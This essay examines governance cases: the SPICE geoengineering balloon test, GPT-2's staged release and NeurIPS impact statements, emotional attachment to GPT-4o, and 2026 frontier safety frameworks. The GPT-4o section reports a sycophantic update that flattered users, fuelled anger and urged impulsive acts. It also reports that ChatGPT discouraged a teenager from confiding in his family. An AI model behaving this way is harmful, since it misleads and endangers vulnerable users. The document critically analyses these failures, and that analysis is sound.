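The gate clearly caused the delay. In a statement published in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Watson gives three reasons for the cancellation. The first is that no international rules governed such experiments, and he personally felt that the test was premature, though many colleagues disagreed. The second is the patent. The third is that the test was meant to inform the project's computer models, so its value fell as the project went on, and another postponement would have amounted to cancellation.

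Hunt said more bluntly that EPSRC had not given permission, that it had taken "a very long time", and that the team had "had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, who had directed the funding workshop, said that the team never passed the gate and that this was reason enough to postpone.

EPSRC stopped the test from going ahead in 2011, but the project partners jointly decided to abandon it. They did so partly because the delay had used up the project's time. The delay may also have had an unplanned effect, since the balloon might otherwise have flown in October 2011, before most of the team knew about the patent.

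The panel asked the team to find out what people thought of the project's purpose, but the team withdrew before a second review could decide how to act on the answers, so the panel never ruled on whether the purpose was acceptable. SPICE is therefore good evidence that a gate can hold up a project over a soft impact, but it doesn't show how a panel would settle a disagreement over purpose.

Macnaghten and Owen, in a review of the process that Watson quotes, thought the framework should have been in place before anyone conceived the project. Watson agreed and added that social scientists should have been at the original workshop. By the time the panel met, EPSRC had already chosen to fund this line of research, and the panel could rule on only one test. Genus and Stirling see the same risk in responsible innovation generally, where people may spend more effort on how to follow a path than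 on choosing it.

### How far the result carries

The balloon test was unusually easy to stop, partly because no company stood to lose a product and no customers depended on one. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, called it "an optional extra". Hunt's group switched to testing kites without water, and the rest of SPICE carried on.

Stopping the test still meant losing evidence about whether the balloon system would work. Before SPICE, researchers had mostly asked what particles in the stratosphere would do to the climate. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* notes that SPICE also treated the cost and feasibility of putting them there as open questions. Shepherd doubted that the system would work. Many objectors wanted to weaken the idea that geoengineering is a cheap alternative to cutting emissions, and the test might have done that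 if it had shown he was right.

Edward Parson and the physicist David Keith proposed a simpler rule. They would ban experiments whose environmental effect exceeds a set threshold and let very small ones, presumably including the SPICE test, go ahead freely. Their rule would spare harmless research a long review, and an experiment's size is easier to check than its purpose. Stilgoe and colleagues reply that such thresholds will not win public trust, because people disagree about where to set them and because the objections to SPICE had nothing to do with its size.

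A gate based on purpose has a loophole, which Stilgoe and colleagues acknowledge. At about the same time as SPICE, a project called E-PEACE ran an outdoor experiment on cloud formation. Its results were clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its researchers did not describe it that way, and it attracted less attention. The SPICE team had been open about its aims and got the harder review. If that happens often, researchers will learn to describe their work more vaguely.

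The gate also worked because one funder held the money. Suppose a funder has a 10% chance of approving a particular controversial test. If the researchers can apply to ten such funders who decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it rises from 10% to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though each funder is as cautious as before.

### Outdoor tests in 2025 and 2026

Something similar has since happened to geoengineering. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. One project, led by Hunt, involves sending tiny amounts of mineral dust up by balloon and bringing them back without releasing them.

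ARIA requires researchers to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any outdoor experiment. Setting these conditions in advance addresses part of Macnaghten and Owen's complaint about SPICE. Local consultation is a sensible way to deal with noise or spray, but people who live near a launch site have no special standing to decide whether the world should have this technology.

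Private ventures do not need a public funder's permission. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons containing sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. After it launched balloons in Mexico without asking the Mexican government, the government said in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in October 2025, about 23 times the SPICE grant, and planned to start outdoor tests as early as April 2026. It is developing its own reflective particle and has sought patents, so the private ownership that troubled the SPICE team is part of its business.

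A company can set up its own gate, as AI developers do with their release thresholds, but it can move or remove that gate under pressure from investors. A law is harder to avoid. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned the release of substances into the air to alter the weather or climate. These bans apply to companies that EPSRC had no power to stop, but they leave little room for a panel to distinguish a small experiment from an attempt to cool the planet.

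## GPT-2's staged release and impact statements at NeurIPS

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. It feared misuse, so it released the model in stages over nine months. The next year NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to discuss the research's effects on society. Both measures came before most people had used a language model.

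### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI also expected GPT-2's successors to improve writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. The post said the public would have to become more sceptical of text online, which was the only change it named in what people could take for granted.

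GPT-2 was still unreliable. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar topics only about half the samples were reasonable. OpenAI knew that other laboratories could copy the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give AI researchers time to discuss the consequences.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI published progressively larger versions of the model. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training.

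| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI announced the full model but withheld it |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI began sharing the two larger versions with partners |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI named four research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI published the full model and a detector for its text |

Researchers at Cornell studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for bias in the model, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after the model was trained further on specialised material.

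In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result measures a human and a model working together. By November the Cornell team had credibility scores out of 10 for three model sizes: 6.07 for the medium, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. This reasoning is sensible for one decision, but a developer who always compares a new model with the last one it released could approve many small increases without ever considering the total.

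The Middlebury researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had said that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A detector that is right 95% of the time would mostly flag human writing if machine-written posts were rare, the same problem that made polygraph screening unreliable. If 1% of posts were machine-written, about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be.

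OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no instances of either. This was weak evidence that the full model was safe, because the public did not have it yet and successful fake text is hard to notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### What the list missed

People later put language models to all four of the feared uses. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, though none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using them. The warning was right about the uses but too early, since these operations used much more capable models than GPT-2. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, who had worked on the GPT-2 decision, as saying that someone can have the right idea about what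 will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

Most people use language models for ordinary purposes. In 2025, OpenAI staff and outside economists analysed ChatGPT conversations and found that nearly 80% were for practical guidance, information or help with writing. About one message in ten was a request for tutoring or teaching. OpenAI had foreseen writing assistants and better dialogue agents in 2019, but it had listed both only as benefits.

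None of OpenAI's three posts about GPT-2 mentioned that students might hand in machine-written essays. Once they could, an essay became poor evidence that a student had learned anything, and some honest students had to prove that they had written their own work. The posts also didn't mention that people might doubt the sincerity of a condolence letter, or turn to a chatbot for comfort they might have sought from a friend. These are changes in what people expect from one another, and none requires a malicious user.

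The staged release revealed a use that the first list had missed. The February post did not mention helping programmers, but by July a company had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2. OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), included programming among the beneficial uses. A small release can correct a forecast within months when one team can build what the forecast missed. GPT-2's staged release could not have shown what happens to trust in essays, because that depended on millions of students having access to a much better model.

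### Time bought, and who used it

Many academic AI researchers thought OpenAI's warnings were overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Fortune (2025). The suspicion was understandable, because OpenAI had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets while withholding it from most researchers. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he approved of a gradual release but questioned the fanfare. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

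The staged release may have been both cautious and good publicity, so it is better judged by how people used the delay than by OpenAI's motives. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes three hopes for the delay: time to test for bias, to prepare for misuse, and for society to adapt. OpenAI and its partners began the first two, though OpenAI called its own bias tests incomplete. There is much less evidence that society adapted. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, nearly four years after the first GPT-2 post, and lifted the ban a few months later. That was a long time to prepare, but the warning had been about propaganda and spam, which gave schools no reason to do so.

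OpenAI also had less control over access to this kind of model than it seemed to. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. The delay lasted as long as it did partly because some competitors cooperated, as the biologists had in 1974. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington also withheld their largest models.

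Later developers could not count on even this much control. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the model's weights, the file needed to run it. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Publishing weights is nearly irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies. OpenAI instead sold access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through its own servers, so it could cut off a customer who misused the model.

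*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Researchers chosen by a company may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. A board might also have broadened the questions studied about GPT-2. OpenAI chose its own partners, and three of the four studied misuse or its detection, which were already OpenAI's main concerns. OpenAI could easily have added a partner that worked with teachers.

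The episode established a habit at some laboratories, though even OpenAI's staff later disagreed about how to interpret it. In 2025 the company described its approach to GPT-2 as too cautious given how powerful the model appeared. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, accused OpenAI of rewriting history and said GPT-2 was an early example of the gradual deployment the company now recommended.

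### A statement in every paper

The NeurIPS chairs told authors submitting papers in 2020 to discuss the "possible societal consequences – both positive and negative" of their work. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper included the longest statement that year, with more than 4,300 words on subjects including misuse, fairness and energy use.

Few authors wrote nearly as much. For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with only "Not applicable". The chairs had allowed this for very theoretical work, and a quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

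Opt-out rates were similar for papers by academics alone (11%), by industry researchers alone (7%) and by both together (9%). Only eight of the 122 industry papers opted out, so industry's lower rate could easily be due to chance. Impact statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all had US affiliations and 135 words in papers whose authors all had Chinese affiliations. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that writing in English or different attitudes to ethics might explain the difference.

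The researchers counted how many statements contained synonyms for "negative" (80%) and "positive" (90%), not how many named a concrete harm. They rightly call this a crude proxy, because an author can describe a harm without using those words or use them without describing a harm. They also cite other researchers' close reading of 300 statements, in which 24% discussed bias, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour. Bias and privacy concern how well accepted values are upheld. None of the themes they cite concerned a change in what people expect of one another.

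Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers about NeurIPS's impact statement requirement, 74% of whom had submitted a paper. The great majority of authors spent less than two hours on their statement, and more than three-quarters thought the conference had ignored it when judging their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it made researchers think about the effects of their work. The sample was small and came from online channels, so it may overrepresent people with strong feelings either way.

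In the rule's favor, most authors made an effort, including three-quarters of the theorists, who were allowed not to. The rule was also in its first year, and 92% of the survey's respondents said that examples would have helped them. But NeurIPS had promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, so a careless answer carried no penalty. Ashurst and colleagues found signs that authors had reflected on their work, but we can't tell from word counts whether anyone did the research differently.

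### From statement to checklist

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, which included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. Any discussion now had to fit within the page limit, so it competed with the technical work for space.

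Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's papers and found that only 32.9% discussed impacts. They closely read a random sample of 231 of these. About 14% of the sample discussed malicious users, and 36% discussed positive impacts, although the guidance had asked for negative ones. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2.2% implemented one. If the sample is representative, about 17 of the more than 2,300 papers, or fewer than 1 in 100, implemented a way to reduce a harm they described.

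The same year, NeurIPS began allowing reviewers' ethical concerns to lead to rejection. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Two-thirds recommended adding something to the paper and 6% recommended removing something. After a reviewer made a specific request, one team agreed to stop using a collection of images that its creators had already withdrawn. This was a small change, but it affected the research itself. The reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often ethics decided the outcome.

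NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts. Its code of ethics asks authors to consider safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception, the environment, human rights and bias. None of these headings obviously covers a system that might lead students to stop writing their own essays. NeurIPS tells reviewers of datasets and evaluations that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors deserve credit for being open about possible harms. Punishing a candid "no" would encourage authors to hide problems, but a conference could still return a paper whose answer was empty, much as the SPICE panel asked for more work before it would approve the balloon.

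### Impact lists written by language models

Researchers have also tried using language models to suggest effects that a paper's authors might overlook. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024), one model summarised the harms of AI reported in a large collection of news stories, and other models wrote their own lists of harms. The researchers then compared these lists with the summary to find categories of harm that the lists lacked.

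*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) also reports training smaller models on the news summaries, which came from 266 news sites in 30 countries. It found that one of these models, Mistral-7B, described impacts about as well as GPT-4, a much larger model, on qualities such as relevance and plausibility. The comparison is little evidence of accuracy, because a plausible harm may never happen.

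*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) extended the news collection to 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. The researchers used a random sample of 300 articles to test how well the model recognised articles about AI's impacts. The collection is a good record of what journalists noticed, and it may reduce the influence of a few laboratories on which harms count. But journalists mostly write about effects that people can already see, so a model trained on the newspapers of 1906 would have learned a lot about dust from motor cars and nothing about the smog they later caused.

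Scenario panels ask people to imagine the effects instead. Kimon Kieslich and colleagues had 119 news readers, technology developers and content creators write short stories about generative AI in the news, then sorted the stories by theme. In a later exercise, 106 Americans wrote about living with a personal chatbot. Stories are better suited than a checklist to showing how a friendship or a family might change. The researchers could check how varied the imagined effects were, but not how likely they were to happen.

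None of these projects compared a list of predicted effects, made before a product's release, with what happened afterwards. GPT-2 would be a convenient test because the 2019 announcement is public and many of the later effects are known. But a current model's training data includes accounts of those effects, so its list would partly repeat what it was trained on. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 2019, or a list that someone dates and seals before a new release and scores a few years later.

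The score should cover both the share of listed effects that occurred and the share of important effects that were listed. OpenAI's list of four feared harms would score perfectly on the first measure and poorly on the second. A list of 47,731 harms would probably do the opposite. At five minutes an entry, one person would need about two working years to check it.

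## Emotional attachment to GPT-4o

In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI warned that people might come to rely on a chatbot emotionally. The safety report is dated 8 August, but the company had already added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May.

Some early testers talked to GPT-4o as if they shared a bond with it, using phrases such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks looked harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It suggested two possible value impacts. People who formed relationships with the model might need less human company, which could help lonely people but might affect healthy relationships. The model could also change manners, because users can interrupt it whenever they like, which would be rude between people.

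Some of OpenAI's staff had seen the first effect much earlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In 2020 OpenAI was supplying a language model to Replika, an app for creating AI friends. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought the arrangement was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

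The public warning is the better starting point for a timeline, because people outside the company could act on it.

| Date | Event | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | OpenAI warns of emotional reliance | 0 |
| Mid-November 2024 | OpenAI surveys users about their feelings towards ChatGPT | About 100 |
| 25 March 2025 | Date of the paper on a four-week trial | 229 |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins to withdraw a flattering update | 263 |
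| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 | 364 |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its standard safety tests | 445 |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 554 |

The warning appeared about three months after the text version of GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT. Most users did not yet have the new voice mode, which OpenAI was still testing with a limited group. ChatGPT grew from about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 800 million that autumn, so a correction in early 2025 would still have come before many of those people started using it.

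### Two studies of emotional reliance

OpenAI had promised to study the problem further, and did so with the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial that 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each of them text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive voice, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

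OpenAI had expected a humanlike voice to increase the risk. On a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence, people in the trial who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 lower than people who used text for the same amount of time. Those who used the professional voice scored 0.07 lower. These small advantages faded with longer daily use.

The amount of use mattered more. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and change in socialising, so time spent accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

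The trial cannot show that heavy use caused any of this, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to continue after the first five minutes. Those who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, but a breakup during the month, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT.

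On average, participants became slightly less lonely, by about 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4. The chatbot might have caused this, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might also explain it.

The trial also hardly reached the people most at risk. Participants used ChatGPT for a little over five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Some of the users Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe talked to it for many hours a day.

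Phang and colleagues looked for such people among ChatGPT's ordinary users. They ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them, and collected 4,076 survey replies. Most of the heavy users they examined rarely had emotional conversations, but a few had emotional cues in more than half of theirs. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. So almost nine months before OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice, it had evidence that changing the model could upset people.

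### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new, noticeably sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered them and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

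The company had tested the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some staff thought it felt slightly off |
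| A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Members set up a chat channel to discuss it. But OpenAI didn't require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance wasn't part of the release process either, even though Phang and colleagues had finished their classifiers by then. Some of those classifiers looked for signs like pet names in the chatbot's replies, so they might have picked up part of the change.

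OpenAI's managers chose to go with good figures over the unease of a few testers, which the company later said "was the wrong call". The A/B test was a particularly poor guide because people tend to enjoy flattery, at least at first, so a more flattering model could have scored even better.

Users complained as soon as the update was out. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The release was a corrigible decision in Collingridge's sense, because the company found the mistake within days and reversed it easily.

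However, the correction left a milder form of the sycophancy in place. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was also among the recent updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "too sycophant-y". OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The loudest complaints were about the April version, so the fast correction dealt with the fault that people had noticed.

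OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Such a rule might have stopped the April update, because some testers had raised concerns before it was released.

### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the company wanted to spare people from choosing between models. There was also a safety argument for the change, because OpenAI had admitted days earlier that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and GPT-5 was less likely to validate whatever users said.

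Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Altman promised the next day to bring the model back for subscribers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him as writing that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities.

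By 12 August all paying users had GPT-4o again. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists the Plus plan at $20 a month. People who had become attached to GPT-4o while using ChatGPT for free now had to pay to keep using it.

The software was barely entrenched, since OpenAI could replace a model for hundreds of millions of people in a day. But users had become attached to GPT-4o over months, and the company had no way to undo that. OpenAI's complete control over the software made the loss worse, because users had no copy of the old model to keep using, as they would with a program on their own computer.

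OpenAI took another six months to retire the model. Meanwhile, it made GPT-4o's successors friendlier, which Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned could encourage unhealthy attachments. The company also had a commercial reason to make them friendlier. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

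OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' warning, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure probably understates demand, because free users could not choose the model.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people. Some of them tried to recreate their companion through OpenAI's service for developers, which still offered the model. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, expected some users to grieve as they would for a friend.

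### Figures on attachment and distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of attachment or serious distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of weekly users (1.2 million people) showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Another 0.15% (1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% (560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The head counts are approximate and based on 800 million weekly users, and the groups overlap.

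Each figure counts people whose messages triggered a detector, not people diagnosed by a clinician. OpenAI warns that because these conditions are so rare, small changes in method can alter the estimates considerably. The figures are also weak evidence of what ChatGPT caused, because many people have suicidal thoughts or psychosis without ever using a chatbot. They describe ChatGPT after GPT-5 became the default, so they can't show how many people GPT-4o affected.

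OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health clinicians and trained a new version of GPT-5 to encourage contact with other people. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated test rated 97% of the new version's answers acceptable, up from 50% for the August version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, so experts have no settled standard for how a chatbot should respond.

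OpenAI then added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. This change followed most directly from the 2024 warning, but came almost 15 months after it. Deciding to use the results seems to have been the hardest part, since the company had surveyed users and built classifiers within about three months of the warning.

People also become attached to chatbots other than ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants like ChatGPT, and mention a Reddit community about AI companions with 2.3 million members. In their trial, people who had previously used companion chatbots ended the month more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than other participants, and those who saw it as a friend socialised less with other people. These are correlations, and people who already see few friends may be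 more likely to look for one in a chatbot.

### Lawsuits and laws

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Users who are attached to the chatbot are likely to have such conversations, so the safeguards may work least well for them.

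By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new cases in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI the same month under consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. These are allegations, and it will often be hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to the suffering of someone who was already ill.

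The private suits mostly concern deaths and mental health crises, which Swierstra would call hard impacts. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company has little basis for a lawsuit. Legislators can act on such effects without waiting for an injury, and several states have done so, mainly to protect children.

California's first law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. In September the state added laws under which developers must assess the dangers a model poses to young users and show what they have done to remove them. An independent auditor must then check the developers' work. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new laws also limit children's chatbot sessions.

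New York's governor signed a stricter law on 28 October 2026, more than two years after OpenAI's warning, prohibiting 12 kinds of chatbot feature for users under 18. LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies may not design chatbots that pretend to be human with children or encourage self-harm, and must check users' ages. The state attorney general can seek damages or have a chatbot shut down. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 companies do not yet have to comply.

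Limiting the law to children avoids the harder question of whether the state should also protect adults from chatbots that pose as friends. Many people think it should protect a 14-year-old, but an adult may know what the chatbot is and want the friendship anyway.

### Whether attachment is a harm

Many GPT-4o users would deny that anything had gone wrong before OpenAI took the model away. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, at least in the short term. Johnson thought socially ostracised or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber pointed out that people also become attached to dogs, cars and houses, and few would treat those attachments as a symptom.

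These users can also object to how researchers measured the harm. The trial's questionnaire on emotional dependence included questions about needing the chatbot and feeling distressed when separated from it. A high score on the same questions about a close friend might be a sign of a good friendship. Calling a high score "dependence" when it concerns a chatbot assumes that the relationship is worth less, which is the point in dispute. Phang and colleagues accept that such judgements are highly subjective.

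OpenAI's later definition is better because it treats attachment as a concern when it comes at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. A user who talks to ChatGPT every evening and still sees friends would not count, but one who stops answering friends' calls might. Some cases remain borderline, such as a housebound person with few relationships to neglect, and someone still has to decide what counts as a loss.

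Users' approval isn't enough to answer the question, because they also approved of the flattering version in the April test. Their standards may also change. A person who gets used to a chatbot that is always available and rarely disagrees may start to find ordinary friends disappointing, and then rate the chatbot even more highly. Researchers could test for this by asking people what they expect of a friend, both before they start using a chatbot and a year later. The OpenAI and MIT studies did not measure this, or whether people who interrupt a chatbot become ruder to one another, which was the other effect OpenAI named in 2024.

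People who disagree about the value of these relationships can still agree that ending them overnight was a mistake. OpenAI either took away something good without warning or, if the attachment was unhealthy, abruptly withdrew support from people who might have been vulnerable. It already had reason, from the November 2024 survey, to make the change gradually, and could have kept GPT-4o available for a few months, told users the retirement date in advance and helped them prepare.

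## What frontier AI developers assess in 2026, and how much time they have

After the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Leading developers now run many tests before releasing a model, but few of the results can hold it back. A company's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will look for and how it will respond if it finds them. Its system cards report test results for particular models. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

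### Hazards that can delay a release

Three leading developers changed their frameworks in 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May and explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

| Company | Hazards it assesses | Rule on release |
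|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI with unintended goals, automated research | Publishes its reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control | Releases a model only after its reviewers judge the remaining risk acceptable |
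| OpenAI | The same weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Does not release a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |

These are nearly all hard impacts. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and a gradual change in friendship would not be a single incident. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and research on societal impacts.

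OpenAI (2026) still bases its approach on an older document, the Preparedness Framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger counts under the framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Swierstra's account of hard impacts would predict most of this list. If people slowly stopped trusting condolence letters, the loss might be irreversible, but nobody has an agreed way to measure it, and most people would hesitate to call it severe. OpenAI defends its high bar in the *Preparedness Framework* as a way to give the worst risks enough attention. That is a fair reason to assess those risks separately, since a team that reviewed every possible effect with equal care might overlook a weapons risk.

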